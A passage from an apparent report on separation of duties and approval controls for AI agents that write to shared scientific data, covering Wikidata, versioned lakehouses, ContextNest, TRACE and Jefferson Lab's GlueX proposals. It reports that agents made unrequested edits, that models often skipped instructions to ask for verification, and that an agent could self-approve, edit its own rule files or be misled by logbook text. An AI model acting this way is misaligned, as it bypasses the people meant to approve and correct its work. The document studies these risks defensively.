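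When only the task is approved, readers can see errors before reviewers do. The number of wrong values on display at any time is roughly the number added each day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts. As an invented example, if a bot makes 10,000 edits a day, 1% of them are wrong and editors take five days on average to fix each error, about 500 wrong values are public at once. Halving the correction time reduces that number as much as halving the error rate, which is a good reason to require bot operators to answer their messages.

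Bulk reversal restores Wikidata but not the copies that other people have made. Alex Lum, a Wikipedia administrator, told Information Age that web scrapers could pick up incorrect text from an article. Wikidata's content is also becoming easier to reuse. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reported that the German Wikimedia chapter had converted 30 million entries into a form that language models can search by meaning. A melting point that was wrong on the day of the conversion stays wrong in the converted copy until somebody updates it, even if an editor corrected Wikidata within the hour. An operator who reverses a faulty run could help by publishing the affected items, the wrong values and the dates, so that people with copies know what to check.

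## Versioned data stores: an agent drafts and another party publishes

In a versioned data store, an agent can write freely to a branch, and the shared version changes only when somebody merges that branch. Mistakes can therefore be corrected before publication, whereas on Wikidata a bot's edits appear at once and editors correct mistakes afterwards. Code hosts already use branches and merges in this way, but their tools are far too slow for tables with billions of rows. Several projects now offer branches for databases and for lakehouses, which keep large tables as files in cloud storage where many programs can query them.

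### One change, from branch to rollback

Suppose the laboratory moves its melting points to such a store and calls the shared version "main". The Fahrenheit conversion could then go as follows:

1. The agent creates a branch from main. The store copies only a list of the files that make up the table, so this is quick even for a very large one.
2. The agent converts the forty values on the branch. Anyone who reads main still gets the old values.
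3. Automatic checks run on the branch. They might confirm that the agent changed exactly forty rows and no other column, and that every value is above absolute zero.
4. The curator reviews the difference between the branch and main, which lists the old and new value for each changed row, and compares it with the instrument files.
5. If she agrees, she merges the branch, and all forty values change for readers at the same moment. Otherwise she discards the branch or asks for corrections, and main stays as it was.
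6. If somebody finds a mistake later, they restore the version from before the merge.

*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a short program that carries out most of this sequence in the lakehouse of Bauplan Labs, a data company. The program creates a branch, runs a job on it, merges the branch if the checks pass, and later restores a table. It does all this through one connection, so an agent that ran it with full permissions would publish its own work. The branch holds the change, but separation of duties depends on who has permission to merge.

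The merge also needs approval binding, because a branch's name points to its latest version, which changes whenever someone writes to the branch. If the curator reviews the branch on Monday, the agent changes a forty-first row that evening, and she merges the branch by name on Tuesday, she publishes a change she never saw. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version-control layer for the database MatrixOne in which a merge can specify a fixed snapshot, so the curator could merge exactly the one she reviewed.

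Rollback has limits too. Restoring the whole table would also undo any correct changes merged since, so the curator might do better to reverse only the forty rows. Rollback also works only if the old version still exists. MatrixOne keeps unnamed history only for a recent window, such as 24 hours, so the laboratory should create a named snapshot before each merge. Named snapshots are kept longer but take up storage.

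### Reviewing a million changed rows

Software can list and merge changes to a large table much faster than a person can review them. Gou and colleagues created a branch of a 100-gigabyte test table in 0.2 seconds, listed a million changed rows in 3.3 seconds and merged them in 16 seconds. Listing and merging each took more than seven minutes with ordinary database queries. A curator who spent half a minute on each changed row would need about 8,300 hours, or four working years, so she has to query the changes instead of reading them all.

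For a conversion, the most useful query looks for exceptions. Every changed row should satisfy

new value = (old value − 32) × 5/9

If the query finds no row that breaks this formula, the agent correctly converted every value it changed, provided that each one was in Fahrenheit. The curator can also count the changed rows, look for changes in other columns and sort the new values to find implausible ones. To check that the original values were in Fahrenheit, she can compare a random sample with the instrument files. Even if 300 sampled rows are all correct, up to about 1% of the million values, or 10,000, could still be wrong.

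The difference does not contain everything she needs:

- A value that was already in Celsius passes the formula like any other, because nothing in the difference reveals the original unit.
- Fahrenheit values that the agent overlooked do not appear, because the difference lists only changed rows.
- If the agent changed a row several times, Git4Data shows only the net result.

Automatic checks will probably remain weakest at catching this kind of specialist error. In *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*, Agarwal, Amini and colleagues (2025) propose that agents run all of a company's data systems, while people only clarify goals, approve actions that change something and receive the results. They expect agents to generate general quality rules but to struggle with domain-specific ones, which their training rarely covers. The proposal is untested, and it would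 leave the human approver responsible for the errors that are hardest to see when comparing versions of the data.

### When two branches conflict

When merging a branch into main, Git4Data compares three versions of each row: the one both branches started from, the one in main now, and the one on the branch being merged. If only one side changed the row, the merge keeps that change. If both sides changed it in different ways, the changes conflict.

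For example, suppose row 7 contains 212. One agent converts it to 100, and the curator merges that branch. Meanwhile, a second agent, working from the original table, finds that the instrument file has 221 and corrects the typing error. When somebody tries to merge the second branch, the result depends on the policy they choose:

| Policy | What happens to row 7 |
|---|---|
| FAIL | The merge stops, and main keeps 100 until somebody resolves the conflict |
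| SKIP | Main keeps 100 |
| ACCEPT | Main takes 221 |

None of the policies produces the correct value, 105 °C. FAIL at least alerts someone to work out the right value. SKIP and ACCEPT settle every conflict in the merge the same way, so whoever chooses one of them may be approving results they never looked at.

Some errors produce no merge conflict. Suppose the laboratory requires each compound to have at least one measurement marked as the reference. A compound has two, and one agent unmarks the first while another agent unmarks the second. Each branch is valid, and both merge without conflict because the agents changed different rows, but the compound now has no reference. Gou and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A laboratory can reduce the risk by rerunning its checks on the merged result before readers can see it.

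Stores that track whole files or tables have more conflicts, because two agents' edits to the same table conflict even when they change different rows. Even so, Sheng and colleagues report only about ten conflicts per 100,000 merge attempts in GitLake. They explain that programs generate the tables, so a conflict arises only when two parties change the same code at once. A table that people and agents edit directly would probably have more conflicts. For code, *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports conflicts in 19.8% of simultaneous pairs of pull requests by the same agent and 41.7% of those by different agents. These rates are not directly comparable with GitLake's, because they cover only changes made at the same time.

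### The agentic lakehouse

GitLake is part of a series of papers by Jacopo Tagliabue of Bauplan Labs and his co-authors about letting agents work on a company's live data. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) argue that a lakehouse can be safe even if nobody trusts the agent. The agent works only through Bauplan's programming interface, never handles the stored files, and writes its changes to a branch. Its code runs without internet access, and the platform can refuse any software package not on an approved list.

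Before a merge, the branch must pass a verifier, a program written by the data's owner that checks it and returns yes or no. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s proposal in which a program comes with evidence that it meets its user's safety conditions. Tagliabue and Greco's version is looser, because their verifiers test whether the tables make sense for the business and rarely prove anything formally. For the melting points, the verifier could be a script that compares each value with the instrument files.

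In the prototype described in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025), the verifier is the last step before production. An organisation that also wants human review can remove the agent's permission to merge into main. The paper describes a sequence in which the platform runs the verifier and an engineer then reviews and merges the branch. This separates the agent from the approver. However, in the paper's example an engineer also requests the repair from the agent and writes the verifier, and the paper sets no rule against the same engineer approving the result.

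Tagliabue and Greco demonstrated the idea on a data pipeline, a series of steps that each build a table from earlier ones. They broke the pipeline by giving it incompatible versions of two software packages, then asked agents running on different models to repair it. They report that success rates varied greatly but give no figures. When a model failed, as GPT-5-mini did, the live data was unharmed. This shows that the approach is feasible, but it is weak evidence of safety, because a failed repair that nobody merges cannot damage main. A harder test would be a repair that passes the verifier but is still wrong.

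In *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) add automatic checks on each table's columns, data types and missing values. These checks could catch a melting point stored as text but not one in the wrong unit. Each pipeline run also gets its own temporary branch. The platform writes the tables there, tests them and merges the branch only if there are no errors, so readers see either all the new tables or none.

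Because that last merge is automatic, an agent allowed to run a pipeline directly on main may be able to publish complete but wrong tables without the curator's agreement. Sheng and colleagues do not specify whether removing the agent's right to merge also blocks these automatic merges. The laboratory should test this, or let the agent run pipelines only on its own branches.

They also used Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for counterexamples, to find a way around the all-or-nothing guarantee. Suppose a pipeline converts the melting points and then recalculates a table of averages, but fails after the first step. Its temporary branch stays open so that people can investigate. A second agent starts from that branch, corrects the spelling of a compound's name and merges its work into main. Main now has the new melting points with the old averages. Hiding failed branches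 would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from reusing the steps that succeeded, and the researchers left open whether to do so. A curator could catch the problem by reviewing the full difference from main, which would include the forty conversions as well as the spelling correction.

The larger practical problem may be the curator's limited time. Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck soon. They have experimented with letting people query several branches at once and get provisional answers before anyone merges them. This would relieve reviewers, but people would rely on data that nobody had approved.

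### ContextNest: authors may not publish their own versions

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies separation of duties to the documents agents read, such as policies and instructions. A mistake in one of these documents can cause many wrong changes. For example, a document used by the laboratory's agents might wrongly list an instrument as recording temperatures in Fahrenheit.

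ContextNest keeps documents in a folder called a vault and gives agents only published versions. In governed mode, every new document starts as a draft, and only someone with the Reviewer role can publish it. A Reviewer can publish other people's versions but not her own, so this is dynamic separation.

ContextNest's server enforces the rule in its programming interface, at the point where a document's status changes. Hiding the "publish" button from authors on a website would not restrict agents, because the server gives them tools to create, edit and publish documents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which language models call outside tools.

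The rule does not apply in ungoverned mode, which is the default. In that mode, ContextNest approves each new document when it is created, so agents can use it immediately. This suits a vault with one user, but a team that keeps the default has no separation of duties. Switching to governed mode takes one line in a configuration file. The switch preserves earlier approvals, so the team should also review documents that authors published themselves before it.

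Even governed mode has several gaps:

- ContextNest records one main author per version. A Reviewer who wrote half of a colleague's draft can still publish it.
- The specification does not cover agents' identities. If the researcher's agent writes under its own account, the researcher can publish the result if she is a Reviewer. GitLab closed this loophole by treating the requester as the author.
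- Other software that uses the format does not have to enforce the rule. A program that opens the vault's files directly bypasses the server.
- The mode and the list of reviewers are themselves in files in the vault. An agent that can edit those files may be able to change the rules.

The published experiments measure whether agents find the right documents and do not test the separation rule. In one experiment, agents answered 97% of 30 questions correctly when they received only published documents selected by tag, compared with 90% to 93% with keyword search.

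### TRACE: accepting work and admitting data

*TRACE* (Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite, 2026) sets out five principles for research teams that use AI: track records, review against sources, accept independently, control transitions, and evaluate corrections. It also presents TRACE-OS, which implements these principles with Git and plain files in a project's folder.

"Accept independently" means that producing work is separate from deciding to accept, return or refuse it. In the paper's invented example, a coauthor comments that a theory section lacks an explanation, and an agent revises the section. The agent also drops a citation and reorders two hypotheses without being asked. Under TRACE, the coauthor sees these choices listed with the revision before deciding, and the team records her decision against the version she examined.

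The accepting party can be another agent, if a named researcher authorises it and remains accountable. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite require the accepting party to be independent of the agent that did the work, so the requester can accept it, as the coauthor does in the example. A second agent running on the same model would apparently also qualify. This rule is looser than GitHub's or GitLab's, and it does not solve the problem of both parties making the same mistake.

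"Control transitions" means that someone checks and authorises material before it enters the work others rely on. In another invented example, a research assistant obtains a panel dataset with repeated observations of each firm. The team keeps the panel outside the project until someone has checked that its firm identifiers match the existing sample, so any mismatch is found before the team builds estimates on the panel. The team records the panel's origin, its version and who admitted it. The principle allows the assistant who obtained the panel to admit it, so a team that wants a second opinion has to add that rule.

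TRACE-OS distinguishes work that nobody has reviewed from work that a model has reviewed, a person has accepted or an authorised agent has accepted. If an agent decides on its own work, TRACE-OS labels the decision as self-review but does not block it. A person can also tell the agent her decision, and the agent records it in her name. This is convenient, but it makes the agent's software the source of the approval record, so an auditor would want a copy of the conversation stored where the agent cannot edit it.

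The principles come from research on how software teams work. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite collected 9,423 publication records, and language models selected 1,412 relevant papers and extracted 15,378 actions from them. The models then kept the 2,139 actions that could apply to research and to work with AI, and in which one party uses what another produced. A program and the models grouped these into 56 activities and then eight families, which the researchers themselves arranged under the five principles.

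The boundaries between the principles depend partly on these choices. When the researchers started from a second model's families, 61% of all the actions stayed under the same principle. Only 54% did for "accept independently" and 38% for "control transitions", and many actions, such as deciding on a proposed change, fit both of these principles. The researchers could still arrange the actions under the same five headings.

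A more serious limitation is that the method counts what papers report or recommend, and common practices are not always effective. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite modelled their approach on Elinor Ostrom's study of how communities manage shared resources such as pastures, but Ostrom looked for what lasting institutions had in common, and TRACE has no similar evidence of success. Its effect on research quality is untested, and the researchers plan a pilot study comparing teams with and without it.

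### A climate review in one repository

*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the heat that human activity releases in cities. The team used Claude Opus to screen 3,035 records and later to extract findings from 577 papers. They kept the search queries, the prompts, every AI run and every review decision in one GitHub repository. Because Git is hard for newcomers, they built a website that displayed each paper beside the model's extraction and saved the reviewer's decision to the repository.

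In 959 decisions about sections of the extracted data, the reviewers modified or rejected the section 627 times (65%). Claude Code users accepted more than 90% of permission prompts, but the two rates measure different things. The reviewers were experts with the original paper in front of them, which probably helped. Some of the 65% reflects criteria that the team tightened as it worked, and the team did not measure how many errors its reviewers missed.

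Screening received less human attention. Two people checked each of the 262 records on which the model was least certain, and they could see its decision. To check the records the model had rejected, the team first ran the screening again, which recovered 25 papers, and then sampled the rest. None of 90 high-confidence rejections was relevant, so the true error rate in that group is probably below about 4%. None of 60 medium-confidence rejections was relevant either, but nine had looked plausible enough at first that the team checked the rest of that group. It found 12 more relevant papers, which shows that a sample with no errors can still come from a group that contains a few.

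The repository made mistakes easier to correct. When an early prompt classified too many papers as evidence of feedback between heat and temperature, the team wrote a new version, ran it on the affected papers and kept both sets of results. The most consequential silent error came from a person who miscalculated a summary statistic, and nobody noticed it for months. The saved history had not alerted anyone to the error, but it let the team trace the cause. The team then moved all its summary statistics into a single file that automatic checks validate.

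## Jefferson Lab: agents may propose but not approve

The climate team could trace its wrong statistic because one repository held the work's whole history. A large physics experiment has records in several databases, and an agent that corrects one can affect results in all the others.

GlueX is a particle-physics experiment at Jefferson Lab, a US Energy Department laboratory in Virginia. It fires a beam of photons at a target and records the particles that come out. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, September 2026) assessed whether AI systems could use GlueX's data reliably and set out controls for agents that work on it. Under these controls, an agent could draft changes and request computing jobs, but a person would have to approve anything consequential.

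### What GlueX stores

GlueX divides its data into numbered runs, which are periods of data-taking. It keeps four main kinds of record:

- Run conditions describe each run, including its beam energy, trigger settings and number of events. The experiment's control and data-taking systems write them automatically to a database called RCDB.
- Calibration constants convert the detector's electronic signals into quantities such as energy. People produce them and add them to another database, CCDB.
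- Event files contain the raw signals, the particles that software reconstructs from them, and the smaller files that physicists make for each analysis.
- Documents include procedures, detector descriptions and analysis notes.

An error in a calibration constant reaches every later analysis because the software applies the constant near the start of the chain. In the simplest case, it calculates a particle's energy *E* from a signal *s* and a constant *g*:

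*E* = *g* × *s*

If *g* is 2% too high, every energy from that part of the detector is also 2% too high, in every run the constant covers. Collecting more events does not help, because the errors all go in the same direction. The reconstructed files leave out the raw signals, so somebody usually has to correct the constant and run the reconstruction again.

People have made this kind of mistake without agents. In February 2024 e-mails in *BCAL z calibration for CPP/NPP*, Jarvis (2024) described poor position measurements from a calorimeter, a detector that measures particles' energy. A colleague had adapted his calibration script for an experiment with a different target position and part of a tracking detector missing, and had probably introduced a bug. The new constants also disturbed the tracking detector's calibration. Another colleague, Elton Smith, traced the problem to constants dated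 14 August 2023. Jarvis proposed reinserting the older constants and checking them before the main production of reconstructed files. These were still available because CCDB never overwrites constants.

According to GlueX's *How to Add Constants*, people should test new constants in a private copy of the database and then add them to the master copy from a computer at Jefferson Lab. The instructions include no step for approval by a second person. Under the same instructions, each user sets the name that the history will show as the author. An agent running on a physicist's computer could therefore add a constant under her name, or perhaps under somebody else's if nothing else checks the name.

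### Three planes of access

Panta and colleagues divide an agent's work into three "planes", each with its own rules.

In the read and discovery plane, an agent may search databases, documents and workflows for anything its requester is allowed to see, as long as the search changes nothing. Each result should come with its authoritative source, a stable identifier, its format version and its validity period. These details matter for calibration constants, because the constant that applies depends on the run, the date and which named variation of the database the job used. An agent given only the run number might fetch today's constant to explain a result that physicists calculated with an older one.

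The much narrower action plane covers requests to change data or start work. Agents should go through each database's supported interface and never receive its password, general command-line access or an unrestricted token. A person approves a consequential change in a separate step, by directly confirming the exact proposal.

In the evidence plane, the system keeps a context manifest and an action record to show what information the agent had and who acted.

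### Five classes of capability

Panta and colleagues also sort what agents might do into five classes by how serious the consequences could be:

| Class | Example | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Read and discovery | Find a set of runs and the constants that apply to them | Only what the requester may see, with stable sources and limits on queries; no side effects |
| Proposal | Draft a corrected run condition or a candidate calibration | Identifies the user and the agent; code checks the format and looks for conflicts; nobody can alter the proposal, and submitting it does not imply approval |
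| Execution request | Run a registered reconstruction or simulation | A fixed list of inputs, an approved workflow and version, limits on parameters and computing resources, and a record of the outputs |
| Approval support | Summarise differences and failed checks for a reviewer | Read-only advice tied to exact sources; no power to approve or to waive a failed check silently |
| High-impact or administrative action | Approve a calibration, publish a record, delete a required copy or change access | Normally closed to autonomous agents; needs a person present, stronger authentication, separation of duties, approval binding and a complete audit |

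Within these boundaries, an agent could find the runs for a new calibration, request the calibration job, propose the resulting constants and summarise the checks for a reviewer, but it could not make the constants official. The word "normally" in the last row allows exceptions, but Panta and colleagues do not give conditions for them.

Before agents can request execution, the laboratory has to decide which workflows they may run. Each workflow should have an owner with scientific authority over it, defined inputs and outputs, an identified software version and limits on its parameters. A script does not qualify just because many people copy it. Under this rule, an agent could not have run the adapted calibration script of 2023 until somebody registered it, and registration would have given the script's owner a reason to look at the changes.

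With approval support, a model helps the reviewer but does not count as one, whereas GitHub has an option that lets Copilot count as a reviewer. Citing an exact source for each statement in the model's summary makes the summary easier to check, but the reviewer still has to open the sources.

### The model chooses and ordinary code authorises

In the action plane, a model may choose a typed operation, such as "propose a correction to a run condition", and fill in its fields. Ordinary code then identifies the requester, checks their permissions and validates the fields. This division makes sense because a model's choices can change with the wording of what it reads. A misleading logbook entry might lead the model to request the wrong operation, but it cannot give the agent a permission it lacks.

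GlueX's current system for requesting simulations shows the risk of working without typed operations. People set up the software by entering shell commands in a free-text comment field. An agent allowed to fill in that form might be able to run almost any command, even if code checked every other field.

For each write on someone's behalf, the agent should use a short-lived credential. If a physicist's agent wants to correct the polarisation angle of run 30020, the credential might contain:

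- the physicist, as the person for whom the agent acts
- the agent's own identity
- the run-conditions service, as the only service that should accept the credential
- the permitted tool and action, here proposing a correction
- the target, here one value for run 30020
- an expiry time a few minutes away
- the approval state, here "not approved"

Most of this is the kind of delegated access code hosts use, but the approval state is the important addition. While that state is "not approved", the service can accept the agent's proposal but must refuse to write the value.

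At a July meeting in Glasgow, Lawrence (2026), of Jefferson Lab, presented a demonstration in which an AI system changed the fields of two magnets in a three-by-three grid of settings and measured the beam's position. The demonstration relied on the prompt, which told the system to "ask for verification" before each setting. A model can ignore such an instruction, as models often did in Jing's test, and apply a setting that nobody has approved unless the control system refuses it.

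### Correcting one run condition

Panta and colleagues list a run-condition correction as an example of a proposal but do not work through one. Suppose RCDB gives the polarisation angle of run 30020, the direction in which the photons' electric field oscillates, as 0 degrees when it was really 90. Some measurements look for a pattern that reverses between these two angles, so data with the wrong label cancel out data with the right one. If a share *s* of the data in a group has the wrong label,

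measured effect = true effect × (1 − 2*s*)

One mislabelled run among fifty of equal size would make the effect look 4% too small. A careful correction could go as follows:

1. The physicist asks her agent why the run looks different from its neighbours. The agent finds 0 in RCDB, but 90 in the control system's archive and in the operators' logbook.
2. The agent chooses the operation for correcting a run condition. It fills in the run, the condition, the old and new values, and links to its sources.
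3. The run-conditions service checks the credential. It also confirms that 90 is a permitted angle, that RCDB still contains 0 and that nobody has another correction pending for the same value.
4. The service stores the proposal in a form that nobody can edit. If the agent wants to change anything, it has to submit a new proposal.
5. A person with authority over the data opens the archive and the logbook, then signs in again to approve this exact proposal.
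6. The service confirms that the approval matches the stored proposal and that RCDB still contains 0. It then writes 90.
7. The system saves the context manifest and the action record.

The checks in step 3 cannot establish which angle is correct, because 0 and 90 are both permitted. The correction depends on the approver looking at the sources in step 5.

Step 6 could erase the old value from the live database. According to Jefferson Lab's *RCDB*, each condition is a name and a value attached to a run number, and a single command can write a condition. Jefferson Lab's notes on another installation of RCDB list an option to replace an existing value. CCDB keeps every version of a constant, but RCDB relies on backups for its history. RCDB already has a staging route for occasional manual corrections, which would be a natural place to add the approval step.

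The two records would contain the following:

| Record | Required contents | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Context manifest | The objects, revisions, validity times, queries and validation reports supplied to the agent | RCDB's 0, the archive reading, the logbook entry, the searches that found them and any check results the agent received |
| Action record | The person, the agent or service that acted, and the versions of the tools and policies in force | The physicist, her agent, and the versions of the correction tool and the approval policy |

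Panta and colleagues do not list the approver, the old value or the new value as part of the action record. Their "complete audit" for high-impact actions might include them, but the laboratory should require all three in every record of a write. Panta and colleagues consider keeping full prompts unnecessary and sometimes undesirable. An auditor could still reconstruct what the agent had been given without reading everything the physicist typed.

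Changing the value in RCDB would not correct analyses that had already used the wrong angle. GlueX keeps the definitions of its analyses in separate code and wiki pages, so no single search can find every result that included run 30020 at 0 degrees. The approver would have to warn the people who might be affected.

### Who approves, and how quickly?

The physicist might be able to approve her own agent's correction. Panta and colleagues require separation of duties for high-impact actions, but they do not define who must be separate from whom. Their examples include approving a calibration but not correcting a run condition. They also require direct human confirmation for "consequential" changes, but they do not specify which changes count or bar the requester from confirming them. Jefferson Lab could solve this by extending its proposed rule for workflows, so that every type of run condition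 has an owner who approves changes, and somebody else approves when the owner is the requester.

It is also unclear what should perform the write once a person has approved it. In the example, the service does, which is simplest because the agent never needs write permission. If the agent performed the write, it would need a new credential for that one proposal.

A third gap is that Panta and colleagues want limits on agents' queries but mention none on agents' proposals. Suppose agents submit 40 corrections each working day and the reviewers can check 25. The backlog grows by 15 a day and reaches 300 after 20 working days. A new proposal then waits 12 working days for review, and the wrong value stays in use in the meantime. The reviewers could catch up by reading less carefully, but that would defeat the purpose of review.

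Grouping corrections would help with some of this. Because RCDB collects its values automatically, one faulty sensor could produce the same error in thirty runs. A reviewer could then examine the cause once and approve a fixed list of thirty corrections. The laboratory could also cap the number of open proposals per agent and deal first with values that affect the next reconstruction.

### What Jefferson Lab has built

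The Energy Department is not waiting for controls like these before it uses agents. Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reported on 3 December that the department was already deploying them across its national laboratories. At Jefferson Lab, the parts that GlueX would need were at very different stages in September:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
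| Catalogue that gives data files permanent identifiers | In production for another programme, the Electron-Ion Collider; extension to GlueX in progress |
| Automatic registration of new data files, with their provenance | Prototype |
| Link between the catalogue and the system that manages computing jobs | In development |
| Document repository | In production, with GlueX's documents moved in but still lacking permanent public identifiers |
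| Interfaces through which agents could query the two databases and propose updates | Proposed |
| Automatic checks on run conditions and calibration constants | Proposed |
| The controls on agents | Proposed |

The evidence plane depends heavily on the catalogue. Panta and colleagues judged GlueX's data against the 15 FAIR principles, a widely used standard for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, and found that it partly met five and did not meet the other ten. No data file had a permanent identifier, so a context manifest could have recorded only where a file was at the time. GlueX's records of the software and constants behind its reconstructed files are also scattered, a related problem that the provenance prototype addresses.

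The researchers reached the verdicts on the 15 principles themselves, and nobody has replicated them. The verdicts are still fairly good evidence because the team inspected the databases and code directly and interviewed the people who run them.

Nobody has tested the agent controls at GlueX, so there is no such evidence for them. Panta and colleagues report no trial in which an agent submitted a proposal or a person reviewed one. Jing's measurements give some reason to expect approval binding to work, but they came from a different system and do not show whether a physicist would notice a wrong angle.

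### Rules at Argonne and NERSC

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, uses agents to help operate instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends rules close to Jefferson Lab's. An approval should apply to a specific target and change, and the system should check it again just before execution. An agent's memory of an earlier approval does not authorise a later action. Suggestions for the facility's shared knowledge wait in a queue, with their evidence, for expert review.

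Du and colleagues go further than Panta and colleagues on two points. They recommend giving agents access in stages: first reading, then proposing, and only later executing selected procedures. They also warn that several agents repeating a conclusion from one logbook entry do not provide independent support for it. Similarly, if an operator copied the logbook's value of 90 degrees for run 30020 from the control system's archive, the logbook does not independently support the archive's value.

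Argonne's practice is looser in that its BAIT MCP server, which connects agents to instruments, has no approval step by design. A request to set a device takes effect at once unless the instrument is busy with a measurement. Du and colleagues argue that approval belongs in the agent's own software, where the operator is, and that separate approval steps in every server would be inconsistent and hard for the operator to see. But they concede that any connected agent software without an approval step will operate the hardware with no review. Jefferson Lab's plan is safer because the service that owns the data checks the agent's authority, whatever software the agent runs on. The central hub that Argonne wants for its tools and instructions does not exist yet either.

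NERSC, an Energy Department computing centre in California, takes a simpler approach in its guidance on AI coding tools. An agent there has the same permissions as its user, who is responsible for any data it changes. NERSC recommends copying shared files into a working directory and letting the agent write only there. The agent can read the shared originals but needs the user's permission to change them. This limits accidents, but the requester and approver are still the same person.

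NERSC also warns of "approval fatigue" from too many routine requests. Its remedy is to let agents work freely within enforced limits and ask only when they need to exceed them. GlueX could do this with calibration constants, since people already test new ones in private copies of CCDB. An agent could test any number of constants in its own copy, and a reviewer would see only the set it proposed for the master database.

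## An electronic laboratory notebook written by people and agents

Jefferson Lab has only proposed its controls on agents, but agents already write to the research database of a laboratory that makes thin coatings. The database, APS ELN, is an electronic laboratory notebook that holds sample records, instrument files and measured values. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited seven months of its use, traced where individual numbers had come from, and rebuilt the parts that had failed. Penkov works in the laboratory, designed the notebook and owns the company that develops it.

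### Whose name is on an agent's entry

People and programs wrote to the notebook 7,710 times in the seven months. Language models made about 2,000 of these writes (26%). They typically left 1 to 2 seconds between writes, compared with 9 to 23 seconds for people. The models' pace exceeded the 20 edits a minute that Wikipedia allows its bots, and was too fast for anyone to approve their entries one by one as they arrived.

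The notebook logs an account and a time for every write, but the accounts revealed little about the agents. Some agents' writes went through Penkov's own account, and others went through an agent account that two processes shared.

An auditor cannot tell Penkov's own entries from those an agent made under the same login. Two processes share the agent account, so the log would look the same whether one stored a result and the other checked it or a single process did both. The time between writes may suggest that a program made them, but it does not identify the program or the person who instructed it. The laboratory could fix this by giving each process its own account and using delegated access to record who made each request.

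### What the audit found

Penkov and Shen selected eight studies by rules they had fixed before looking at the records, then traced each one from the sample to the stored numbers. The notebook linked samples to instrument files, but most of the links from files to numbers were missing because people had typed in numbers without noting which file or software had produced them.

The audit compared 26 typed values with the attached files. Thirteen matched, four differed, and nine had no counterpart in any file. About one in four of the 17 comparable values differed, but with so few values the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. A difference is not always an error. An instrument measures hardness by pressing a tip into the coating several times, and the average depends on which dents the researcher includes. The notebook had no record of that choice.

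One value was certainly wrong. Somebody had recorded a coating 319.4 metres thick, almost certainly meaning nanometres.

The agents made a different mistake in the two studies they recorded. They left their results out of the notebook's table of values. One study had 14 rows of inputs and no results, and the other had 79 items and 397 files but no values at all. The agents did report results in the text, where they wrote the source file and the identifier of the accepted analysis beside every number, and the few numbers that Penkov and Shen spot-checked all matched. A person could read these results, but software could not search or check them.

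In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had already found similar gaps in the laboratory's archive. The mirrors are stacks of very thin layers, whose thickness researchers work out by fitting a model to an X-ray measurement. No fit in the archive had a link to its source file, and one fit file was attached to the wrong sample. For two samples, the recorded value came from a first fit, although later fits gave different values.

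The audit is fairly credible because it exposes faults in its first author's own product. But Penkov and Shen used agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 to collect facts and check numbers against the records, so the audit of agents' record-keeping relied partly on agents. The researchers reviewed the text the agents helped to write. They also published a pseudonymised copy of the audit trail and the comparison of values, which lets others repeat much of the work, though the full database remains private.

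### A source record for every number

After the redesign, every value carries a record of its source, which can be one of four kinds:

| Kind of source | What the notebook records | Can software check the value again? |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The file, the program that read it, that program's version, and the name of the quantity | Yes, by reading the file again |
| Derived | The formula, its version and the input values | Yes, by recalculating |
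| Manual | That a user entered or edited the number directly | No |
| Unknown | Nothing about the origin | No |

If somebody edits a value that a program read from a file, the notebook relabels it "Manual" and keeps a note of the original program.

For some quantities the file is not enough, because the result also depends on a choice. The hardness value depends on the dents included, so the notebook now stores that selection with the number. Let *f* be the file, *s* the selection and *r* the reading program. A stored value *x* passes the automatic check if

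*r*(*f*, *s*) = *x*

The check, which Penkov and Shen call a drift check, also flags a value if the program's version has changed or the file is missing. It does not depend on the agent's honesty, since a made-up number attributed to a real file would fail the next time the check ran. However, the check only compares the reading program's output with its own earlier output, so it misses errors the program repeats. If the program ignored the unit in a melting-point file and returned 212 for a value in Fahrenheit, it would return 212 every time and the value would pass.

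Agents can now submit a source with each value through the Model Context Protocol, and the cited file must belong to the same branch of the project. This prevents an agent from citing a file from an unrelated project, but it would not catch a file that somebody had attached to the wrong sample. The server also accepts values with no source and labels them "Unknown", and the drift check cannot test these values.

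For some calculated quantities, the agent does not submit a number at all. It chooses the inputs, and the server applies a registered formula. The first such formula gives the wear rate *K* of a coating after a weight has rubbed back and forth across it:

*K* = *A* / (2*FN*)

Here *A* is the cross-section of the worn track, *F* the force and *N* the number of cycles. In one test study, three measurements of the track averaged 0.00598 mm², with a force of 9.81 newtons and 1,000 cycles. The server calculated 0.00598 / (2 × 9.81 × 1,000), or about 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimetre. It stores the input values it used, so the drift check detects the change if somebody later edits the force.

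The notebook also checks whether new numbers are plausible. Administrators can set a minimum and maximum for each type of value, and a second rule compares a value *v* with its stated uncertainty *t*:

|*v*|/1000 ≤ *t* ≤ |*v*|

The coating of 319.4 metres had an uncertainty of 15.3, which lies between 0.32 and 319.4, so this rule would have accepted it. A rule limiting thickness to one millimetre would have rejected it. A plausible value in the wrong unit would still pass both rules.

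The notebook computes a digest of each file when somebody uploads it, and can later reread the file to check whether it has changed. It uses MD5, an old hash function that is good at detecting accidental damage. But people can construct two files with the same MD5 digest, so a laboratory worried about tampering should prefer a newer function.

### Testing the new notebook

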